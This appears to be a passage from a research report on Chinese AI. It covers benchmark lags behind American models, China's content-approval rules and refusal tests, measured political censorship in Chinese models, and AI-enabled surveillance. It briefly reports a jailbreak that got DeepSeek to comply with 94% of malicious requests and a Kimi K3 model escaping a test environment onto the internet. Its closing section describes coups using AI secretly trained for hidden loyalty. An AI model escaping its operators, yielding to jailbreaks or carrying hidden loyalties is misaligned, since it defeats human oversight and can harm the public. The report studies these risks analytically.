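Similar disagreements recur with other Chinese models. The table gives each model's lag in months at or near its release.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own benchmarks | about 2 | 2 or less, for coding | under 2 |
| Artificial Analysis's main index (yaroslavvb; scaling01 for K3) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
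| Artificial Analysis's Progress Index (Raschka) | – | – | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's index (scaling01's preliminary calculation) | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 | 4 | – |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (UK AISI) | about 7 or more | just under 7 | – |
| Several domains combined (CAISI) | 8 | 6 | – |

Estimates of how far behind Chinese developers are depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of model, partly because developers can prepare for public tests. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, close to Opus 4.6's 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai may have trained its model on tasks like the public ones, or the training data may have included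 some of the answers. GLM-5.2 may also just be bad at rewriting whole programs.

The estimated lag also depends on the mix of subjects tested. More than half of Artificial Analysis's main index consists of coding and agent tasks, according to scaling01, and automatic checking makes training easier in these areas. The firm's Progress Index, which Raschka used, instead combines tests using item response theory, and it puts K3 roughly twice as far behind as the main index does.

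The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average in the first five months of 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. For each day, the researchers measured the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the current best open one. Uncertain scores make it harder to establish a significant difference, so this rule tends to shorten the lag. If only the best estimates of the scores are compared, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was at least five months behind, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher the previous November.

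### Tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding comparison by 1,679 points to 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Such rankings are usually scaled like chess ratings, so a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

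The two results cover different kinds of work, since a web page can please a user in many ways, while one wrong step can ruin the answer to a long calculation. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 notes, none of the benchmarks dealt with cybersecurity or very long texts, and few dealt with serious mathematics.

In the joint British and American cyber test, models received 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tried to build attacks from them. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of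 the 41 flaws.

The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, so it is weaker evidence about well-protected targets.

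The testers switched off some safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. The results therefore show what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the others because it is based only on the V8 test.

A large gap in scores does not necessarily mean a long lag. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported scores on the V8 test of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that report, so the set-ups may have differed slightly. Still, K3 was not far below GPT-5.5, which was only 12 weeks old when K3 appeared. American cyber scores had risen so quickly in the spring and summer that a model a few months behind could score less than half as high as the leaders.

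Results on general tests were closer in the autumn. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind on the day its weights became public, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. America's best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December, so the lag of open-weight models isn't explained only by the fact that many of them are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September, and five points behind on Epoch AI's. But @IT reported the same month that K3 came only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests AI agents on practical work.

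### When China will reach today's frontier

All these lags look backwards, asking how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese models will need to match the best American model of today. The two are equal only if both countries progress at the same speed:

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ American points gained per year

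forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ Chinese points gained per year

scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's public models gain 18.1 points a year on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's gain 13.8. With a gap of eight points, the backward-looking lag would be about 5.3 months and the forward-looking lag seven. If Anthropic sped up while the gap was still eight points, the backward-looking lag would get shorter, although Moonshot would need just as long to reach the same target.

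In July 2026 scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its April release, or between late December 2026 and March 2027. Chinese progress was faster than that on at least one index. Raschka's figures imply that K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which is slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, so a Chinese model caught up with Fable 5 on that index in under five months. The forecast used a different index, on which Chinese models had done worse, so it may still prove right on that one.

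Longer-range projections disagree. scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's main index, but never on Epoch AI's. Mozilla measured progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimated that closed models are 4.4 months ahead, but that this length doubles every 5.5 months for them and every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. The larger problem is that small errors in the two fitted growth rates can move the crossing point by years or remove it altogether.

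There are reasons to expect the gap to widen. American companies are building much larger data centres, and they can use more copies of better models to speed up research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said it may already be growing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on live feedback from their users. Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers for lack of chips, would find that hard to match. None of these advantages had lengthened the lag on Raschka's measure by November.

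### Models that outsiders cannot test

Allowing for the time that developers hold models back before release, the lag between finished models is

true lag = measured lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got Fable 5, its near equal, about three and a half months later. If a Chinese developer had matched Fable 5 and held its own model for two weeks before releasing it, the true lag would have been about three months longer than the gap between public releases. ChinaTalk's allowance of two extra months is therefore plausible as an average, though the delay varies from model to model. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty, which would have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

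Chinese release delays have the opposite effect, making the lag look longer than it is. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, so counting from the release of the weights adds up to 11 days to the lag. According to @IT, the wait between announcement and weights has been getting longer across the industry, and commercial reasons have become a more important cause than safety reviews. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. If other Chinese companies do the same, the lag of open-weight models will overstate China's overall lag.

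A company that keeps its best model private also slows its rivals' learning, because they can't distil it. American developers could then increase their true lead while public tests showed Chinese developers catching up.

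## Rules on what AI models may say and do

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it has to show the government that its model gives acceptable answers. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the Measures as an extension of the country's existing censorship, in which companies police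 content under the CAC's supervision.

### From training data to launch

A new chatbot needs two filings, one for the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and one for the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The process is easier for an app that only calls somebody else's filed model. Its maker registers with the local office and, according to Digital Policy Alert, must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

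*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the tests. It took effect in November 2025 and starts with the training data. The developer samples each website or dataset before collecting from it, and rejects the whole source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the developer samples again, then filters everything that remains with keyword lists, software classifiers and human spot checks.

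The finished model must avoid 31 kinds of risky content. To test it, the assessor draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which the developer must update every month. There are also two smaller banks, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
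| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions in the last check cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refused to discuss China at all would fail. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A developer therefore can't pass with a keyword filter alone and has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. But a model that gives one bad answer in ten to risky questions can still pass, so the service needs filters as well. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and requires providers to act against users who keep entering banned content.

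By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions, according to the Party-owned Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. The number of filed services was 64 in December 2023, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these are not counts of models or companies. The figures also don't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

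The CAC continues to check AI services after they launch. It began a campaign against improper services in April 2026, and Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the first phase removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, along with nine open-source datasets. The 14,000 removals are over six times the number of services and apps on the register, so many AI products were apparently reaching users without approval.

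Police also inspected filed models and services. More than 60% of the companies they inspected in 2026 had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. One leading developer let its suppliers vet and train outsourced labellers without oversight. The police also complained that most operators lacked verifiable controls over how data moved and had concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers, so companies seem to have worked hardest on what the CAC tests.

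### Questions that Chinese models avoid

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

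Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, were about 8%, so the gap between Chinese and American models is less consistent for accuracy than for refusals.

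Chinese training text or Chinese customers' tastes, rather than regulation, could explain these differences, but two results suggest they aren't the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and a model's refusal rate depended far less on whether the questions were in Chinese or English than on its country of origin. ChatGLM, which refused least, also came out before the 2023 Measures took effect. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't establish cause, since ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023.

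In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a tighter design. They gave ten models the same request several times, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when it concerned China, which general caution can't explain. In a second experiment, the models' refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it supported or opposed the government. The models were more reluctant to help with peaceful pro-government rallies than with statements of opinion.

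Earlier researchers had found the same priority in China's censorship of social media, where censors often leave harsh criticism up but remove calls to gather. But the models also refused to write some plain criticism. Liu and colleagues think the incentives differ because the state learns something from complaints it leaves online, while a developer only runs a risk by letting its model write them.

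*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) matched 32 questions on subjects sensitive in China with questions on Western parallels, for example pairing the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored its answer on the Chinese subject but not on the Western one. Because one model was enough for a pair to count, the result is better evidence of how many subjects are affected than of how often a typical model refuses.

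Companies also have some room in how they apply the rules. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting various claims. Most Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when the claim was well founded but critical of China than when it was harmless. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the exception.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025, and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one dataset. DeepSeek V3.1 followed the misleading line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. These rates are fairly low,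 and lower than one might expect from the refusal figures.

CAISI later used a larger set of questions, so its later scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI has since reportedly stopped publishing such results. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, questioned that decision in an August letter to the Commerce Department.

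### In the weights or in the service

A developer can train a model to refuse, which builds the refusal into the weights and every copy of them. It can also put a filter between the model and the user, which affects only people who use the developer's own service. Analysts can tell the two apart by running the same weights on machines the developer doesn't control.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) happened to test Kimi K2.6 through both Moonshot's own service and another host. Moonshot's service refused 20 questions about company reports. Eight concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report has nothing political in it. The model answered all 20 through the other host, so the refusals must have come from Moonshot's filter.

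CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, without the company's filters, so the Party narratives it found were in the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, suggests that filters and training operate together. The researchers asked DeepSeek's service to comment, in Chinese, on 646 subjects that China had censored. It returned an error or a blank for 12 of them. For another 72, about 11%, R1 discussed the subject in its reasoning but gave an answer that contained none of the key words. R1 evidently had information about these subjects, so missing training data can't explain why its answers left them out.

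The difference between filters and training may also explain why tests disagree on whether censorship varies by language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts. The chatbots gave almost the same refusals and official phrases in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese. CAISI, however, found that Kimi K2 Thinking answered much more freely in English than in Chinese. A chatbot's filter can block a subject in every language, while training may affect answers mainly in the language the developer used for most of it.

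Distillation can also remove censorship that is in a model's weights. The American company CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. For example, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. CTGT tested only one such pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship did not carry over.

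American models are an imperfect standard of comparison. Developers everywhere use training data that includes text from Chinese state media, and Fortune (2026) reports evidence that this text affects American models too. It does not report evidence that Beijing planned this.

### Does political control slow progress?

Compliance takes time and staff. Beijing's city government says it has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was about that far behind the frontier when it was released. But the filing rules apply to public services, not research, so a developer can train its next model while it waits. The delay probably hurts its customer numbers more than its models' capabilities.

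Missing data could do more harm. The 5% rule can exclude a whole website because of a small part of it, and the standard also calls for foreign data to be "reasonably combined" with domestic data. So little of the web is in Chinese that developers who followed the standard strictly would be badly short of text. They seem not to, since they pre-train on much the same web text as their American rivals. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its more stringent measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

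Overly cautious models also refuse some harmless requests. Besides the Nintendo questions, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. Such mistakes are annoying but rare in ordinary work. In the financial test, only 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%) by eight Chinese companies' models ended in a lasting refusal.

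Those who think control has done little to slow AI progress can point to the models themselves. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* judged some years ago that censorship had not badly damaged the quality of answers to questions that don't trigger it, and Chinese models have since come within months of the frontier. Kristy Loke makes the same case for the period since 2023 in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. Chinese developers also trail by less than one would expect given their shortage of chips, so there is no unexplained delay to attribute to censorship. However, distillation could be hiding such a delay, and a country can advance quickly even if its rules slow it down.

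To settle whether content rules make models less capable, a developer would have to train two copies of a model with the same compute, one under the rules and one without them, and compare them on tasks with no political content. The tests should cover history, law and social science as well as mathematics and code, because political control could well have no effect on a model's performance in a programming contest but greatly weaken its analysis of why a local government defaulted. No published study has made this comparison on a frontier model, so the claim that censorship holds back Chinese AI in general remains unproven. The evidence so far suggests that it does not have a large effect on coding and mathematics.

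### What "safety" means in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have mostly used it for public order and control of information. The standard's 31 risks reflect this use. They cover political and other banned content (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), the rights of individuals (seven), and accuracy and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine (two). None is explicitly about help with biological weapons or a model escaping its operators' control, although the standard does include instructions for developers to check for hidden backdoors.

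Developers mostly follow the regulator. Graylin found at the 2026 World AI Conference that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation, considered the existing rules burdensome, and gave little priority to loss of control. Some told him that American chip restrictions made matters worse by leaving them less compute for testing. That may be true, but the argument also serves the interests of people who want more chips.

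Tests of misuse support his view. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A model can therefore do well on political questions and still help a criminal who words a request the right way. Khanna's letter notes that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American test. Khanna adds that K3 got out of a test environment and onto the internet in August. An OpenAI model had done something similar in July, so this failing is not unique to Chinese models.

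Attention to these dangers has grown, mostly outside the companies. Paul Triolo, also writing in Graylin's collection, describes a network of institutions that now test for them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools to evaluate models and agents, and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic risks. But Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, which gives it a conflict of interest when it evaluates competitors. The warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion shows that the subject has reached the Party's publications, but none of the pass marks covers it yet.

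Moonshot is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving up capability to limit misuse. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But its predecessor scored only 33%, so the new model is still much better at hacking, presumably because hacking depends mostly on general programming skill.

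Removing the material suits an open-weight model better than training the model to refuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can train a refusal away fairly cheaply, but would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. The standard's list of 31 risks does not include hacking by name, so Moonshot probably did more than approval required.

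## Surveillance, repression and the security of the ruler

Chinese police forces inspect AI companies and also buy from them. They buy facial recognition software, which matches faces on camera to a database of identities, and they let the sellers use huge amounts of street video. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, argue that this trade can strengthen both the regime and the industry. Unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, which makes later unrest less likely. The contracts also give companies money and data, which help them write more software, including products for private customers such as shops. As the software improves, the police have more reason to buy it.

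If this loop worked for AI in general, repression would make states technologically stronger, and forecasters should expect more from repressive states than they would predict from those states' institutions alone.

### Protests, police contracts and software

The researchers combined several sets of records. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 in a global database of news reports. They also found 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and Chinese facial recognition companies among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one of these, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers used the industry ministry's register to see what software each company released.

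A simple comparison of protests and purchases could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have more of both. The researchers looked for unrest that depended partly on the weather, since a thunderstorm may affect whether people gather but has no obvious connection with a police budget. They used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather alone predicted little, so the method relies on days when there was unrest elsewhere. They compared places within the same quarter of the year to remove the effect of nationwide changes.

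Testing whether the technology works was harder, because the police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The researchers asked if weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. The table gives some results in standard deviations, a measure of how far places and quarters typically differ from the average.

| Step in the loop | Estimated effect |
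|---|---|
| Unrest leads to purchases | One standard deviation more unrest was followed by 0.20 standard deviations more police AI contracts in the next quarter (0.35 to 0.38 using the weather method) |
| Purchases dampen unrest | One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter |
| Contracts lead to software | Companies released about ten more products within two years (49%), roughly half of them for private customers |
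| Contracts lead to exports | Winners of police contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than winners of other government contracts |

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is good. Purchases were only slightly higher just before an episode of unrest, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back, as one would expect if the police were reacting to the unrest.

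The dampening effect matters most to a ruler, but it is less certain. The true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half, by the published margins of error. Two checks support the result. AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect on unrest. Surveillance cameras without AI also had no clear effect, but cameras and AI together had a larger effect than AI alone. However, unrest was measured from news reports, so the same pattern would appear if police became better at keeping protests out of the news. The researchers reply that censors do not usually target reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats. Even if they are right, a system that discourages a gathering when the weather is good for protests may do much less in a national crisis.

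The software result depends on the comparison. Police contracts in restive places led to about ten more products than other government contracts in the same places. Adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduces the difference to about four, with a margin of error that includes zero. The researchers think this adjustment removes too much, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. They also acknowledge that a new product is usually a small invention that does little to advance the technological frontier.

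A police contract gives a company prestige and connections as well as data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) isolates the effect of the data by comparing companies whose first police contract came from a place with many new high-resolution cameras per person with those whose first came from a place with few. Three years later, the companies with more data had released an extra 1.9 commercial products, a gain of about 20%, and an extra 2.9 government products. More than half of the commercial gain appeared in the third year. A company can train an algorithm to follow a suspect from one street camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. The companies that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded on average, but their output had not been growing faster before they won them.

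China also sells the technology abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones. The averages for mature democracies were 1.6 and 2.4. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest, with no sign of an increase beforehand. They did not buy more of other advanced Chinese technology in those years, so a general rise in trade cannot explain the pattern. The researchers built their list largely from company announcements and news reports, which are good evidence of sales but weak evidence of how well the systems worked for their buyers.

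### From faces to general-purpose models

The loop depends on data that companies can get only from the state. In 2019 Premier Li Keqiang estimated that government agencies controlled 80% of China's data, and no private company films as many faces as the police do. Language models need different data, mainly public web text and tasks with checkable answers, so surveillance video will not teach them skills such as repairing a computer program.

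Police contracts are also small compared with what frontier developers spend. Among the few Chinese surveillance exports with a published price, the median contract was worth $22.5 million, while DeepSeek raised more than 300 times as much in its first outside funding round. Domestic contracts may differ in size, but a frontier developer would need a great many of them to pay for its chips. ChinaTalk estimates that surveillance, military-related and industrial AI together use less than 2% of China's computing power. If the police began running large models on everyone's messages, they would compete with developers for scarce chips, which could slow progress.

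Open weights weaken the loop further. A police department can download a capable model from DeepSeek or Alibaba and pay a local contractor to install it. The developer that trained the model then receives neither money nor data.

Different companies also lead in surveillance and in general-purpose models. Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision, three of the surveillance companies in the research, are not among the developers closest to the American frontier, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. In an American government ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite, Chinese companies had the four most accurate facial-recognition algorithms, and Chinese and Russian companies had five of the top ten. Russia also uses the technology for political control. Strong demand from the police may be enough to produce good facial recognition, but in Russia it has not produced a developer near the frontier in general-purpose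 models.

The loop could still extend to some kinds of newer AI. Court files, medical records and tax cases contain expert decisions that a developer could turn into training tasks, and the state holds most of them. Street video might help models learn about the physical world, an approach many Chinese researchers consider a route to AGI. This would be hard to test. The facial-recognition research could draw on 7,837 companies, but China has only a handful of frontier developers, so a single unusually talented team could mask any effect of government contracts.

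### Does autocracy discourage innovation?

An older school of economists would not have expected China to come this far. They argue that people put years of work into an invention only if they expect to keep much of the reward. A ruler unchecked by independent courts can seize a successful company or imprison its founder, so people invent less or go elsewhere. Rulers may also resist new technology because it creates wealthy people who do not depend on them, and corruption can draw talented people away from invention. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge these dangers, citing Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who by their account spent months in detention after angering the Party.

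A ruler may treat a technology differently when it helps him stay in power. The Soviet Union was strong in aerospace and imperial Germany in chemical engineering, and both states supported fields that gave them power. A ruler who expects to keep needing AI also has a reason not to seize its inventors' property, which could make his promises to respect it more believable.

The two arguments are compatible, because a government can support companies that make police software while frightening those that run payment systems or news sites. The net effect is hard to measure. The researchers found no sign that police contracts reduced innovation at other facial-recognition companies, but they could not observe other fields. An engineer who spends five years on crowd monitoring, for example, might otherwise have worked on language models. Their results therefore do not show whether China's AI industry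 as a whole is better off under the present system than it would be under a freer one.

The mechanism does not require an autocracy either. US military research helped create the internet, and democratic governments also give companies access to sensitive data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in use, including an American network of licence-plate readers and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It found pooled government data, gaps in regulation and weak human oversight in both democracies and autocracies. If police data gives companies an advantage, any state willing to share such data can gain part of that advantage.

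### The authoritarian data problem

Repression can also spoil the data used to train a regime's own AI. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so posts that would reveal discontent become rare. An AI system trained on the remaining posts has few examples of what it is supposed to detect, so it becomes less accurate as repression increases.

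Rulers have long had trouble learning what a frightened public thinks. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) notes that this is why some of them create petition systems or quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read. Yang tested whether machine learning changes this, using an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI censors became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. This is a serious weakness, because a ruler most needs to know what people think when they suddenly stop hiding their views.

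Users make the problem worse by adapting. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that they invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones, so a system that learned last month's terms may miss this month's. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. He is surely right about opinions that nobody expresses, since they leave no posts for a model to read. But he may be too pessimistic about puns, because his censorship experiment dates from 2023 or earlier and today's models can often work out an unfamiliar pun from its context.

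Data from democracies also help authoritarian states build AI for repression, as Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. A model can learn what criticism of the Party looks like from people in Taipei or Toronto who have little to fear. Censorship and propaganda can in turn affect AI built in democracies. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) give evidence of this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. In their experiments, adding a little state-scripted text to a model's training data changed its political answers. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the same amount of other Chinese media or ordinary Chinese web text had less effect. If Chinese officials asked such a model about the public mood, its answers could be a polished version of their own propaganda.

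This problem affects facial recognition much less, so Yang's result is consistent with the evidence from police contracts. Frightened people can hide their opinions, but cameras can still record their faces in public. AI is therefore likely to be better at identifying who attended a protest than at predicting who will attend the next one.

Protest organisers are also hard to predict because they are rare. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 people planning a protest, and an AI system flags 99% of them and only 1% of everybody else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other residents. A regime willing to punish innocent people could detain everyone flagged, at the risk of provoking the unrest it feared. Otherwise, it would need officers to investigate about 100 people for each organiser they found.

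### Replacing the people who can refuse

Rulers need such officers, but the officers can refuse orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. The Party imprisoned him and found other commanders who would obey. In Romania that December, the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within days. One refusal rarely brings down a ruler, but he has to worry about how many others will follow.

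Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegitimately has always needed the help of many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a leader would need far fewer of them and could insist on systems that obeyed only him. The argument concerns AI much more capable than facial recognition, along with machines that can use force.

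Weaker AI may already help with a related problem, which is that informers and local police have interests of their own and may exaggerate threats, hide failures or protect their friends. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists cheaper surveillance and help with these loyalty problems among AI's main advantages for autocrats. A speaker in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* agrees that a machine could replace human watchers whose incentives differ from the ruler's, but adds that citizens and civil society can use AI too.

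Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A ruler with such a force still depends on police, but less on officers who patrol and more on those who read the alerts. These officers can also ignore what they see, and there may be fewer colleagues to notice.

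### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists have long described a guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Rulers often respond by dividing their forces, rotating commanders and creating a separate guard to watch the army. These measures make a coup harder, but they also tend to make the forces worse at fighting.

A ruler who relies on AI instead of soldiers and police could face the same dilemma with the people who run it. Someone has to train the system, install updates, guard its weights and keep the chips running. A ruler who has replaced 100,000 police officers with AI might depend on a few hundred engineers, whom he could watch closely but could not easily replace. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a developer could train a system to be secretly loyal to someone else and to behave normally until it has a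 chance to help that person. Few rulers could check for this themselves, so most would have to trust the people who check for them.

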